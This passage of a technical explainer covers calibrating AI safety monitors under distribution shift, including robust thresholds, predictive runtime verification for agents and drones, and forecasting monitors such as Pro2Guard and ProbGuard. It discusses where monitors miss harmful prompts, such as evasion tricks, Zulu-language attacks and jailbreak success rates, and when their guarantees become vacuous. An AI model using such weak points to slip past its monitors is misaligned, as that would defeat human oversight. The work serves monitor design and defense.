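For the KL divergence, the left-hand side is the divergence between two coin flips, which statisticians write as kl(*b*‖*a*). With a target of 5% and a radius of 0.01, the developer solves kl(0.05‖*a*) = 0.01, or

0.05 · ln(0.05/*a*) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/(1 − *a*)) = 0.01.

The left-hand side is 0.0057 at *a* = 0.03, which is too small, and 0.0163 at *a* = 0.02, which is too large. At *a* = 0.025 it is 0.00998, and searching a little further gives *α*′ = 0.02498. Multiplying by 1,000 and rounding down gives 24, so the threshold is the 24th smallest score.

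The chi-square divergence needs no search. With *f*(*t*) = ½(*t* − 1)², the left-hand side simplifies to (*b* − *a*)²/(2*a*(1 − *a*)). Setting it equal to *ρ* gives a worst-case miss rate of

*b* = *a* + √(2*ρa*(1 − *a*)),

and solving for *a* with *b* = *α* gives

*α*′ = [*α* + *ρ* − √(*ρ*² + 2*ρα*(1 − *α*))] / (1 + 2*ρ*).

At a radius of 0.01 the adjusted target is 2.7%.

The factor of 2 under the root is easy to get wrong because it depends on how the chi-square divergence is defined. It belongs with *f*(*t*) = ½(*t* − 1)² and disappears with (*t* − 1)², which other authors use. Cauchois and colleagues define the divergence with the ½, but later in the same paper they print the equivalent formula for coverage, with the 2, beside (*t* − 1)². A developer who measures the shift with the ½ but omits the 2 from the formula gets an adjusted target of 3.2% at a radius of 0.01, and the worst-case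 miss rate is then about 5.7%.

The table gives results for several radii. The false alarm rates come from the toy model at the adjusted target, and rounding down to a whole rank raises them slightly.

| Distance | Radius | Adjusted target | Threshold among 999 | False alarm rate | Fewest harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 | 5% | 50th smallest | 8.8% | 19 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 4% | 40th smallest | 11% | 24 |
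| Total variation | 0.03 | 2% | 20th smallest | 17% | 49 |
| Total variation | 0.05 or more | 0 | flag everything | 100% | no number is enough |
| KL | 0.01 | 2.5% | 24th smallest | 15% | 40 |
| KL | 0.05 | 0.81% | 8th smallest | 28% | 123 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.27% | 2nd smallest | 41% | 372 |
| KL | 0.5 | 0.00009% | flag everything | 96% | about 1.17 million |
| Chi-square | 0.01 | 2.7% | 27th smallest | 14% | 36 |
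| Chi-square | 0.1 | 0.86% | 8th smallest | 27% | 115 |
| Chi-square | 0.5 | 0.23% | 2nd smallest | 43% | 438 |

The adjusted target shrinks so quickly in the KL rows because of the logarithm. Once *a* is small, the second term of the equation stays near −0.049, so ln(0.05/*a*) has to grow by 2 for every 0.1 added to the radius, which divides the adjusted target by about 7.4. With the chi-square divergence, the adjusted target shrinks only in proportion to 1/*ρ* at large radii, because squaring the ratios makes the divergence much larger when a shift makes a rare kind of prompt many times more common.

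### When the guarantee is vacuous

The last column of the table gives the smallest number of harmful prompts, *n*, for which the ranking rule yields a threshold. The rule requires *α*′(*n* + 1) to be at least 1, so *n* must be at least (1 − *α*′)/*α*′. Zhao and colleagues state this condition for their robust verifiers and note that, when the shift is measured in total variation, no amount of data satisfies it once the radius reaches the allowed error rate.

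Under KL and chi-square, the adjusted target never reaches zero, so a guarantee is always possible in principle with enough data. But a new service with only 100 confirmed harmful prompts needs an adjusted target of at least 1/101. With an original target of 5%, this limits the radius to about 0.04 in either total variation or KL.

Cauchois and colleagues prove a bound that weakens gradually as the real shift grows beyond the radius. If the developer allowed for a KL shift of 0.01 and the real one is 0.05, the miss rate can reach about 8.8%, compared with about 13% with no allowance.

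### Small changes to every score, large changes to a few

An *f*-divergence compares how often each value occurs in two distributions and ignores how far apart the values are, so it can be large even when a change is harmless. Suppose a language model used as a judge gives only ten different scores, as GPT-4o did on the emails described earlier, and after an update it gives 0.84 wherever it used to give 0.85. The score 0.84 never occurred in calibration, so the KL divergence is infinite. If a third of harmful prompts used to score 0.85, the total variation distance is a third. Yet lowering the threshold by 0.01 would fully make up for the change.

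*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ambiguity set with two numbers, *ε* and *ρ*. A distribution belongs to the set if it can arise from the calibration distribution by moving every score by at most *ε* and then replacing up to a share *ρ* of the cases with anything. In the worst case for a monitor, every harmful score falls by *ε* and a share *ρ* of harmful prompts drops below the threshold. The developer therefore takes the score at level *α* − *ρ* and subtracts *ε*. This is the total variation rule when *ε* = 0, and it only subtracts a margin from the ordinary threshold when *ρ* = 0. The guarantee is still vacuous when *ρ* reaches *α*.

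Two shifts in the toy model show how much the choice of distance matters. In one, every harmful score falls by 0.2, perhaps because attackers have learned to phrase requests a little more politely. In the other, the share of harmful prompts using a trick that always gets past the monitor rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 31 in 1,000. Both shifts raise the miss rate at the ordinary threshold from 5% to between 7% and 8%. The table gives the false alarm rate needed to guarantee 5% misses, assuming the developer knows the exact size of each shift.

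| Shift | Total variation | KL | Lévy–Prokhorov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harmful score falls by 0.2 | flag everything (radius 0.08) | 18% (radius 0.02) | 12% (*ε* = 0.2, *ρ* = 0) |
| A trick grows from 0.1% to 3.1% | 17% (radius 0.03) | 35% (radius 0.077) | 17% (*ε* = 0, *ρ* = 0.03) |

Total variation works well when a small share of prompts changes completely, while a margin is better when many prompts each change slightly. KL handles both cases with a more conservative threshold, as long as the new scores also occurred in calibration. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which concerns safe planning, gives robust thresholds for both *f*-divergences and the Lévy–Prokhorov set.

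Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers that return a list of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They added random noise to the test images and replaced up to 5% of the labels with a neighbouring one. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell further below 90% as the changes grew. Their method, which uses the Lévy–Prokhorov set, and the chi-square method of Cauchois and colleagues both still met the 90% target. The two methods gave lists of about the same length on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but the Lévy–Prokhorov lists were much shorter on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Aolaritei and colleagues could set *ρ* directly to the share of replaced labels, whereas they had to tune the chi-square radius by trial.

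They had this advantage partly because they created the shift themselves. To set *ε*, they needed to know how much a change in an image can change its score. The theoretical bound was too loose to be useful, so they picked a smaller factor that worked. They also tried photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, where nobody had designed the shift. Some pairs of *ε* and *ρ* gave 90% coverage with lists of about 7 out of 182 labels, but finding those pairs required the labels of the test photographs, which an operator would not have in advance. Text has no obvious measure of how far apart two prompts are, so a developer would have to set *ε* directly in units of the score.

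A margin on the score might also seem to help when calibration data are scarce. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the conformal approach of moving to a stricter level, in simulations with no shift, a 90% coverage target and 95% confidence. One common conformal formula gave no usable threshold with fewer than 170 examples, while a margin gave one from a single example. With 1,000 examples, the conformal threshold was 4% to 22% more cautious than the ideal one, and the threshold with a margin was 3% to 10% more cautious.

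But the margin that worked was six times as large for one score distribution as for another, so a developer who chooses a margin by trial has no guarantee without knowing which distribution applies. Long and colleagues have a formula for a safe margin, but it requires the density of the scores to stay above a known minimum, which rules out scores with long thin tails. A tighter conformal formula also needed only 29 examples.

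### Changed inputs and changed labels

Some shifts are visible without any labels. Suppose an assistant gains an upload button, and prompts with attached documents grow from 10% to 30% of traffic. The total variation distance between the old and new mix is 0.2, so a robust threshold with a 5% target would flag everything, even though the operator can see exactly what has changed by looking at the prompts.

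Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, therefore separate changes in the inputs from changes in the labels for a given input. To correct for changes in the inputs, they weight each calibration example by how much more or less common its input has become. They estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. Each weight is proportional to the classifier's odds that the input is new.

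In the upload example, each calibration prompt with a document gets a weight of 3 (30% divided by 10%) and each typed prompt a weight of about 0.78 (70% divided by 90%). The same weights apply within the harmful prompts, as long as any given prompt is as likely to be harmful as before. Suppose 99 of the 999 harmful calibration prompts have documents, and 30 of these are among the 50 lowest scores. Those 50 then have a combined weight of about 106 out of 997, so the old threshold would miss about 10.6% of harmful prompts. The developer lowers the threshold until the prompts below it have at most 5% of the weight. The new prompt's weight counts as below the threshold, just as the added 1 did in the unweighted formula.

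This correction needs no radius, but errors in the weights can reduce coverage. Ai and Ren show that the loss of coverage is at most proportional to the weights' average error. They also propose a version for inputs with many dimensions, such as text. Its loss of coverage depends on the product of two estimation errors, so one accurate estimate can make up for a poor one. Neither version can handle a completely new kind of prompt, because the calibration set has no examples of it to weight.

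Ai and Ren bound changes in the labels with an *f*-divergence radius. They find the adjusted target as Cauchois and colleagues do and apply it to the weighted scores. The radius limits how much the probability of each label can change for almost every input. This suits a gradual change among reviewers, for example when the share who would mark a prompt as harmful falls from 60% to 57%. No useful radius covers a new policy under which questions about drug doses, previously always safe, are always unsafe, because for each of those prompts the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. In that case, the developer has to relabel the calibration set under the new policy.

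The guarantee limits the share of all traffic that is both harmful and missed. When harmful prompts are rare, this is much weaker than limiting the missed detection rate among harmful prompts to 5%. Ai and Ren give the condition for a valid guarantee under total variation as *α* ≥ *ρ*/2, but with the function ½|*x* − 1| that they use to define the distance, it should be *α* ≥ *ρ*.

### Calibrating for the worst case and training for it

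Distributionally robust training also uses ambiguity sets, but it changes the score itself, whereas robust calibration moves only the threshold. Robust training minimizes average error under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set around the training data, rather than average error on the training data itself, as ordinary training does.

Robust training alone does not establish the monitor's error rate. Cauchois and colleagues object that robustly trained models often lose accuracy, may still fail under natural shifts, and come with few tools for checking their performance on new data. They therefore take the model as given and focus on making its stated confidence valid. Long and colleagues add that developers often choose the radius in robust optimisation by validation, to balance robustness against caution. A radius chosen this way does not guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

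Calibration, by contrast, cannot improve the score. In the toy model, allowing for a total variation radius of 0.03 raises the false alarm rate to 17%. If robust training moved the average harmful score from 3 to 3.5, the rate for the same guarantee would be about 7%, which is lower than the original score's rate with no allowance for a shift. If training instead reduced accuracy and lowered the average to 2.5, the rate would be about 33%. Developers can tell whether robust training helped by calibrating both scores to the same adjusted target and comparing their false alarm rates on separate safe prompts.

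## Predicting a violation before it happens

A robust threshold limits how often a monitor misses a violation, but an alarm can still come too late. An aircraft below its minimum height has already broken the rule, and an AI agent that has sent a payment may not be able to get it back. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a monitor that observes the first part of a flight, predicts the rest, calculates how well the whole flight would follow a written rule, and subtracts a margin for prediction errors. The margin includes the worst-case adjustment from the previous section to allow for a bounded shift between the simulator and real flights. Researchers call this predictive runtime verification, and the 2025 extension by Zhao and colleagues added "distributionally robust" to the name.

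### Writing the rule as a formula

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its basic parts are inequalities, such as "height is at least 60 feet". A rule joins them with "and", "not" and "until", and with "always" and "eventually" over a stated period. In the running example, an F-16 fighter jet must always be at or above 60 feet from time step 0 to time step 105.

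The formula also gives a number for how comfortably each flight obeys the rule or how badly it breaks it. For a single inequality, this number is the distance from the limit, negative if the inequality is violated, so a height of 72 feet scores 12 and a height of 55 feet scores −5. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, "eventually" takes the highest, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "not" flips the sign. An F-16 whose lowest height is 72 feet therefore scores 12 for the whole flight. A positive score means that the flight obeys the rule. Researchers call this number "robustness", but it is unrelated to distribution shift, so "rule score" is a clearer name. Flipping its sign gives a suspicion score with a threshold of zero.

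Longer rules are scored in the same way. In the drone experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a drone must always stay at least 10 metres above the ground and 18.75 metres from the centre of every obstacle, and it must eventually pass the 600-metre mark. If its smallest margin on the two distance limits is 3 metres and it flies 20 metres past the mark, it scores 3, the smaller of the two. Because the score compares different kinds of margin directly, whoever writes the rule has to choose units in which equal margins of clearance and progress matter about equally.

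### From a forecast to a lower bound

The basic version, which Zhao and colleagues call the accurate algorithm, calibrates errors in the rule score itself:

1. Train a model on simulated flights to predict the remaining steps from the steps so far.
2. Take a separate set of calibration flights. For each one, compute the rule score with the predicted steps and again with the real steps, and subtract the real score from the predicted one. A large positive difference means that the forecast was too optimistic.
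3. Rank these errors and choose a margin *C* that only a small share of them exceed. With no shift, that share is the error rate *α* that the developer allows. With a total variation radius *ρ*, it is *α* − *ρ*.
4. During a real flight, compute the predicted rule score and subtract *C*. Raise an alarm unless the result is above zero.

In the F-16 example, the bound may fail on 20% of flights. Subtracting the radius of 0.142 leaves 5.8%, so with 2,000 calibration flights, *C* is the 116th largest error, at about the 94th percentile. Without a shift, it would be the 400th largest. Suppose the 116th largest error is 8 feet and the 400th largest is 4 feet. If the lowest predicted height is 67 feet, the predicted rule score is 7. The robust bound is 7 − 8 = −1, so the monitor raises an alarm. It would not raise one with the ordinary bound, which is 7 − 4 = 3.

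On at least 80% of flights, the true rule score is then at or above the bound. This holds for any predictor because larger errors lead to a larger margin, though a larger margin also causes more alarms.

The 80% in this guarantee is an average over all flights, including those the monitor flags. Zhao and colleagues describe a positive bound as showing that the flight will obey the rule with 80% probability, which does not follow. If the monitor clears 30% of flights, up to two-thirds of those could break the rule, because the guarantee allows up to 20% of all flights to be cleared and then break it. Like the guarantee of Ai and Ren, this one barely limits the missed detection rate when violations are rare. To limit that rate, a developer would have to calibrate on flights that did break the rule.

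The guarantee also covers only a single forecast made at a time chosen in advance. If the monitor makes a new forecast at every step, each bound holds on 80% of flights, but the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher than 20%. The developer can avoid this by calibrating on the largest error across all the forecasts in a flight, as Schirmer and colleagues did with the highest step score in an output.

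### Finding which part of the rule is at risk

The accurate algorithm returns one number for the whole rule. If the number is negative, the operator cannot tell whether the drone is about to hit an obstacle or will merely arrive late. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed two interpretable variants, which bound every inequality at every future step and then combine the bounds with the same lowest-and-highest rules. Both need a formula without "not", so that lower bounds on the parts give a lower bound on the whole. Any formula can be rewritten this way.

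Variant I bounds the system's future positions. The error on a calibration flight is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any future step. Forecasts usually get worse further ahead, so the method divides the error at each step by the largest error seen at that step on other flights before taking the largest. The margin defines a ball around each predicted position, and the monitor searches each ball for the point that does worst on each inequality.

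Variant II measures how much the forecast overstates each inequality's score at each step, instead of measuring errors in the positions. It scales these errors in the same way and calibrates the largest. It needs no search during the flight.

The variants are usable under a shift because they take the largest scaled error. The group's earlier verifier instead divided the allowed error among the predicted steps. With 20% allowed and five steps, each step would get 4%, and the guarantee would be vacuous at any total variation radius of 0.04 or more. With the 516 steps in one of the group's experiments, a radius of about 0.0004 would be enough to make it vacuous.

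The variants also differ in speed. The times below are for swarms of drones and leave out the time needed to make the prediction.

| Method | What the operator learns | Calibration, 5 drones | Each flight, 5 drones | Each flight, 10 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Whether the whole rule is at risk | 22.6 s | 0.05 s | 0.09 s |
| Variant I | Where each drone may be, and which inequalities are at risk | 0.09 s | 3.1 s | 7.8 s |
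| Variant II | Which inequalities are at risk, and when | 11.4 s | 0.09 s | 0.19 s |

A check that takes almost eight seconds is too slow to be much use to a swarm in flight. Variant I also tends to give the most cautious bounds, because the worst point in a ball may be one the drone would never reach. Variant II is better when the operator needs an explanation, but the accurate algorithm is better when the operator needs only the alarm.

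### Results on a jet, a robot arm and drones

For the F-16, Zhao and colleagues took one simulated flight and added random noise to the height at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The monitor used 100 steps to predict the next five. Over 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights, the accurate algorithm reached the 80% target only with the robust margin. Both interpretable variants reached it even with the ordinary margin, because their bounds were conservative enough to cover the shift.

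The same paper tests a simulated robot arm that picks up a box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down. The rule requires the box to reach both places and to move slowly near the inspector. In the tests, the box started one centimetre further along each horizontal axis. The interpretable variants again stayed above 80%.

The drone experiments used a swarm simulator with 14 obstacles. The reference speed was 6 in calibration flights and 5.9 in test flights. This slowdown of less than 2% gave an estimated total variation distance of 0.172, which used up most of the 20% allowance. With 500 calibration flights, the margin moved from the 100th largest error to the 14th largest. The robust accurate algorithm's coverage was centred above 80%.

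Zhao and colleagues then monitored rules about the whole swarm, using a logic that adds "somewhere" and "everywhere" to "always" and "eventually". One rule required the first drone always to be within six seconds' communication time of some drone flying below 50 metres, which could pass messages to an observer on the ground. The ordinary margin gave coverage below the target, and the robust margin raised it to the target. The estimated radius was 0.140 for five drones, 0.077 for seven and 0.145 for ten.

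The method works in these experiments, but at an error rate that few operators of a safety monitor would accept. If the bound could fail on only 5% of runs, every radius in the experiments, from 0.051 for the robot arm to 0.172 for the drones, would make the guarantee vacuous.

The 2025 paper also compares three predictors on the five-drone rule, with a target of 70% and a radius of 0.217. The bound held on 78% of test flights with a recurrent network, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer, the design behind today's language models. These figures come from a single run with 100 test flights, so the one-point shortfall at 69% is well within chance variation. The transformer made by far the worst predictions, and despite its high coverage, its bounds were not very informative about individual flights. With the interpretable variants, the bound held on every test flight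 for all three predictors, well above the 70% target.

### How the experiments chose the radius

Zhao and colleagues chose the radius using flights from the deployed system. They computed the prediction errors on flights from both settings, fitted a smooth curve to each set of errors, and measured the area between the curves. They did this for each algorithm's errors and took the largest result. They say this was only for validation, and that in practice the radius is a setting to tune, as in robust control. The experiments therefore confirm that the margin is wide enough when the radius is right, but they don't show that an operator could have known the radius beforehand. An operator with 500 complete flights from the deployed system, as in the drone experiment, could recalibrate on them instead.

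The method also worked because its radius only had to cover the shift in the forecast errors, which are single numbers and had shifted by at most 0.142. The F-16 noise is simple enough to calculate the total variation distance between whole flights, which is about 0.74 because small differences add up over 106 steps. A guarantee for every distribution of flights within that distance would be vacuous.

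An operator might be able to set a radius without any new data, as in the robot arm example. Moving a 20-centimetre square of starting positions by one centimetre along both axes gives a total variation distance of just under 0.1. If nothing else changes, the distance between the error distributions cannot be larger, and the estimates were 0.051 and 0.076. An operator who knew only that the boxes would sit up to a centimetre off could have set the radius to 0.1 and kept the 80% guarantee by setting the margin at the 90th percentile of the errors.

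### What carries over to a language model

The same mathematics applies to a language model, with the flight replaced by the sequence of tokens in an answer or the sequence of steps an agent takes. The predictor can be anything, the calibration set can contain answers instead of flights, and the same inequality limits how far the errors can shift.

Some rules for agents are easy to write in temporal logic, such as "always get the user's approval before sending a payment" or "never write to files outside the project folder", and a program can check them from a log of actions. "Never help with a crime" is harder to translate because it has no such test. A learned score has to replace the inequality, so the guarantee applies to the score and not to whether the model helped with a crime.

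Even for checkable rules, the margin doesn't help if the score is only yes or no. Suppose a rule scores 1 when obeyed and −1 when broken. The forecast error is 2 when the predictor wrongly expects the agent to comply. If this happens on more than the adjusted share of calibration runs, the margin is 2 and the monitor flags everything. Otherwise, the margin is zero and the monitor repeats the predictor's verdict. A forecast with many possible values, such as a probability, avoids this problem.

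The predictor must forecast text that the model has not yet written. One way is to sample several continuations and score each, and another is to train a small model to predict the result. Ferrando suggests that language models could supply such forecasts themselves, with the monitor ignoring predictions it cannot verify. A calibrated margin would be more precise, since it allows for the predictor's mistakes without detecting them.

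Suppose a monitor forecasts, after ten tokens, the highest suspicion score that the full answer will reach. The developer has 999 complete answers, lets the bound fail on 10% of answers and allows for a total variation radius of 0.05. The margin is the 50th largest underestimate among the 999. If this is 0.2 and a score of 0.8 counts as unsafe, the monitor stops every answer with a forecast of 0.6 or more.

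A simpler design gives a more useful guarantee because it limits the missed detection rate among harmful answers, which the margin method does not. The developer can use the forecast itself as a suspicion score and set its robust threshold as in the previous section, on answers that turned out to be harmful. Both designs require the calibration answers to run to the end so that the developer knows how they turned out. For agents, that means letting harmful runs finish in a sandbox.

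### Two monitors that forecast unsafe behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that forecasts what an agent will do. The monitor is called Pro2Guard here, its original name, because an unrelated monitor is also called ProbGuard. Pro2Guard describes each state by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often each state followed another in recorded runs and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In a household example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so the estimated probability of that move is about 17%.

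The monitor uses the chain to compute the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and the probability is 0.86, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The monitor can also handle a small part of signal temporal logic, namely rules of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow within so many steps". It starts a countdown at the trigger and records a violation if the countdown runs out. One rule in the driving tests gives a car ten seconds to move off after a light turns green and the road is clear.

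The warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65% in a household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, which still completed 80% as many tasks as before. The strictest setting, which halts the agent, cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The other tests used a driving system that was not a language model. In those tests, the monitor gave up to 15.8 seconds' warning at a threshold with no false alarms, but in one of seven scenarios the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead until Wang and colleagues made the threshold stricter.

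Pro2Guard guarantees that, with enough recorded runs, the chain's computed probability of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true probability, with a chosen confidence. The guarantee assumes that the agent in use behaves like the recorded one, with no allowance for a shift, and that its next state depends only on its current one. A warning in the prompt may itself break the first assumption by changing how the agent behaves. Wang and colleagues deliberately used only 30 runs per scenario in the driving tests, well below what the guarantee needs, so the results are evidence that the forecasts are useful, but the guarantee does not cover them.

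In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to forecast whether a language model's answer will end up unsafe. To make training data, they stopped answers after 5 to 15 tokens, sampled 16 continuations from each stopping point, and had a judge model label each one. The monitor learns to predict the share of unsafe continuations from the prompt and the probabilities of the model's 50 most likely tokens at each step, including those it did not choose. Because the monitor does not need the model's activations, it can work on models with different designs.

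After ten tokens, ProbGuard's forecasts were much closer to the sampled shares than those of 13 other methods. On one set of harmful prompts with Qwen3-8B, its average squared error was 0.014, against 0.115 for the best alternative. The comparison somewhat favours ProbGuard, which trained on the same kind of target that the test used, while most of the others learned to label text. Without a monitor, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Qwen3-8B on about 54% of prompts from one collection and 38% from another. With the largest version of ProbGuard, no attack succeeded on more than 1% of prompts in either collection. Huang and colleagues do not report how many harmless answers the monitor would stop at the same threshold.

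Huang and colleagues call ProbGuard's forecasts calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the answers with a forecast of 0.3 turn out unsafe, which differs from the word's meaning in conformal prediction. They measure this on test prompts, and the method doesn't limit the calibration error on new ones. They chose the thresholds to balance missed detections and false alarms on validation data, with no bound on either error rate. A developer could bound the rate of missed detections by calibrating the threshold on ProbGuard's forecasts for answers that turned out harmful.

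### The missing robust monitor for language models

Neither monitor accounts for a shift in the prompts. Two searches of preprints posted since June 2025 found no language model monitor whose threshold is calibrated for every distribution within a divergence radius, although one may exist elsewhere. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists recent conformal methods for language model safety, which limit toxic output, improve factual accuracy or decide when to consult a stronger judge. Its own method controls the average risk over a long run without assuming anything about the distribution, which differs from a guarantee that holds for every distribution in a set.

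The closest match is the detector in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026), built by fine-tuning several language models to classify network traffic. It gives each prediction as a set of possible labels. By the total variation limit from the previous section, the chance that the set includes the right label falls by at most the distance between the calibration scores and the new ones. A fall in coverage therefore shows that the scores have moved at least that far. An attacker who could query the model's scores lowered coverage by up to 19 percentage points, so the distance in that case must have been at least about 0.19.

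Robotics researchers also use the robust margin for control. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a safety override takes over from a learned controller as soon as the worst-case rule score turns negative, and *When Environments Shift* uses the same correction to plan safe routes. Researchers in these fields can run a simulator at a slightly different speed and measure how much the errors change, but a chatbot operator has no simulator of next month's users and has to estimate the radius from the prompts themselves.

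## Measuring how far the prompts have moved

A chatbot operator has to choose the radius before the prompts shift, then check whether the actual shift stayed within it. The operator can base the radius on variation within the calibration set, earlier shifts, or known families of prompts. If only the mix of prompts has changed, the operator can reweight the calibration prompts instead of choosing a radius. Once the monitor is running, the operator can use labelled prompts to check whether it still meets its target.

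### A radius from the calibration prompts

The procedure that Cauchois and colleagues propose looks for weak spots in the calibration set itself. If the 999 harmful prompts are a mixture of several kinds, a threshold that works for each kind also works for any new mixture of them. Often nobody has labelled the kinds, so the procedure searches for groups that the model handles badly. For a monitor, it would work like this:

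1. Turn each harmful calibration prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Pick a random direction in the space of embeddings and line up the prompts along it.
3. Among all stretches of the line that hold at least a chosen share of the prompts, such as a third, find the one with the highest miss rate.
4. Repeat this for many directions (5,000 in one simulation). Choose the highest threshold at which the worst stretch misses at most 5% in, say, 95% of the directions.
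5. Find the radius for which the worst-case rule gives the same threshold.

Suppose step 4 gives the 20th smallest score, which corresponds to an overall miss rate of 2%. The same threshold results from a total variation radius of 0.03, a KL radius of 0.016 or a chi-square radius of 0.023. The operator could use the threshold without computing a radius, but computing one shows that the threshold also protects against every other shift of that size, including shifts unrelated to the directions tried.

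The minimum share in step 3 limits how cautious the result can be. Even if every miss fell within a single third of the prompts, an overall miss rate of 1.7% would keep the miss rate in that third to about 5%. The total variation radius therefore never exceeds about 0.033, or 0.045 if the stretches can be as small as a tenth. A completely new kind of prompt is in none of the stretches, so the procedure does not account for it.

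Cauchois and colleagues tested the procedure on the rebuilt image benchmarks described earlier. Ordinary conformal prediction covered the right label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. Using a radius estimated from the original images raised coverage without making the lists of labels much longer. The researchers still call their way of choosing the radius heuristic and list the right level of robustness among the open questions.

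Another of their experiments shows why the distance between inputs is a poor basis for choosing the radius. They shifted the inputs of nine tabular datasets and used a chi-square radius of 0.01 for all of them. On one dataset the inputs moved by 3.65, yet average coverage stayed above the target. The threshold depends only on the scores, which evidently shifted much less than the inputs.

### A radius from past shifts and known families

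An operator can use the sizes of past shifts to choose a radius for the next one. Suppose the operator labels a sample of harmful prompts every month and measures how far the scores move from each month to the next. If the next change is exchangeable with 19 earlier ones, it has at most a 5% chance of being larger than all of them, by the same ranking argument that sets the threshold. The largest past change is then a reasonable radius. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) refines this approach for business decisions such as planning for uncertain demand. It trains a model on earlier tasks to predict the radius for a new one, then adds a conformal margin for the model's errors. Its radius is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

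Few chatbots have been through 19 comparable shifts, and a new feature or a newly published jailbreak may cause a change unlike any of the earlier ones. Sampling noise also inflates the measurements. For two samples of 100 harmful prompts from the same distribution, the largest gap between their cumulative score distributions averages about 0.12. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, it is still about 0.04. A total variation radius of 0.05 makes a 5% target vacuous, so noise alone can use up most or all of the allowance. Comparing only the miss rates at the threshold in use is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 prompts. But an operator with 1,000 fresh harmful prompts could recalibrate on them instead.

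An operator can also estimate the shift from known families of prompts by holding one family back, setting the threshold on the rest and counting how many of the held-back prompts the monitor misses. For the Llama-2 detector described earlier, the miss rate was about 6% on attacks that evolve prompt templates and 97% on attacks that use Zulu, a gap of 0.9. No useful radius covers a complete switch from one family to the other. But if Zulu attacks grow from nothing to 3% of harmful prompts, the overall miss rate rises by 0.03 × 0.9, or 2.7 percentage points, which a total variation radius of 0.03 covers. The radius is therefore roughly the share of harmful prompts that could switch to a kind the monitor never catches.

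A generous guess at the size of the shift makes the lists of accepted labels longer. Long and colleagues tried many sizes of Lévy–Prokhorov set on corrupted images. The lists grew steeply with the margin on each score and more gently with the share of cases allowed to change completely. In one comparison, they combined an allowance for changed cases with a margin carried over from tests without a shift. The threshold then exceeded the highest possible score in 34% of trials, and in those trials the method accepted every label.

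### Why unlabelled traffic cannot supply the radius

Operators have far more unlabelled prompts than labelled ones, so it is tempting to compare last month's suspicion scores with this month's and use the distance as the radius. The trouble is that the scores of all traffic are a mixture:

all scores = (1 − *π*) × safe scores + *π* × harmful scores,

where *π* is the share of harmful prompts. The operator sees only the left-hand side. Suppose the share of prompts scoring above 0.8 doubles from 1% to 2%. There may be more attacks of the familiar kind, in which case the missed detection rate has not changed. Or people may have started writing crime fiction that looks dangerous to the monitor, which affects only false alarms. The harmful prompts may also have changed at the same time, with many of them now scoring below the threshold. The three cases call for different responses, and the scores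 alone cannot separate them.

Changes in the harmful prompts matter most and are the hardest to detect. In the earlier example with one harmful prompt in 1,000, a new kind of attack moved all traffic by only 0.0001. The operator would need tens of millions of prompts to distinguish that from chance, and an equally small drift in the safe prompts would hide it. A distance of 0.001 over all traffic is enough to replace every harmful prompt. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about an earlier coverage bound for data that are not exchangeable. That bound depends on the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data, which nobody can estimate without the correct labels for the new data.

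Labeling is also slow because harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers have to read about 100,000 random prompts to find 100 harmful ones. They could find them much faster among flagged prompts, but that sample leaves out the harmful prompts that the monitor missed.

### Weighting the calibration prompts

Unlabelled traffic is enough to estimate the weights that Ai and Ren use when the mix of inputs has changed. These weights also hold among harmful prompts, up to a constant factor, on the assumption that any given prompt is as likely to be harmful as before. The weight of a calibration prompt *x* is the density ratio

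*w*(*x*) = (how common *x* is in new traffic) / (how common *x* was in calibration).

For a new prompt with weight *w*_new, the threshold is the largest calibration score *τ* for which

(*w*_new + total weight of calibration prompts scoring below *τ*) / (*w*_new + total weight of all calibration prompts) ≤ *α*.

The constant factor multiplies every weight, so it cancels. If all weights are 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary ranking rule.

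A small example with four harmful calibration prompts and a 40% target shows the effect. Suppose prompts with an attached document have grown from a third to two-thirds of traffic, so their weight is 2. Typed prompts have fallen from two-thirds to a third, so their weight is 0.5. The new prompt has an attached document.

| Candidate threshold | Kind of calibration prompt | Weight | Share below, unweighted | Share below, weighted |
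|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Document | 2 | 1/5 = 20% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 0.5 | Typed | 0.5 | 2/5 = 40% | 4/7 = 57% |
| 0.7 | Document | 2 | 3/5 = 60% | 4.5/7 = 64% |
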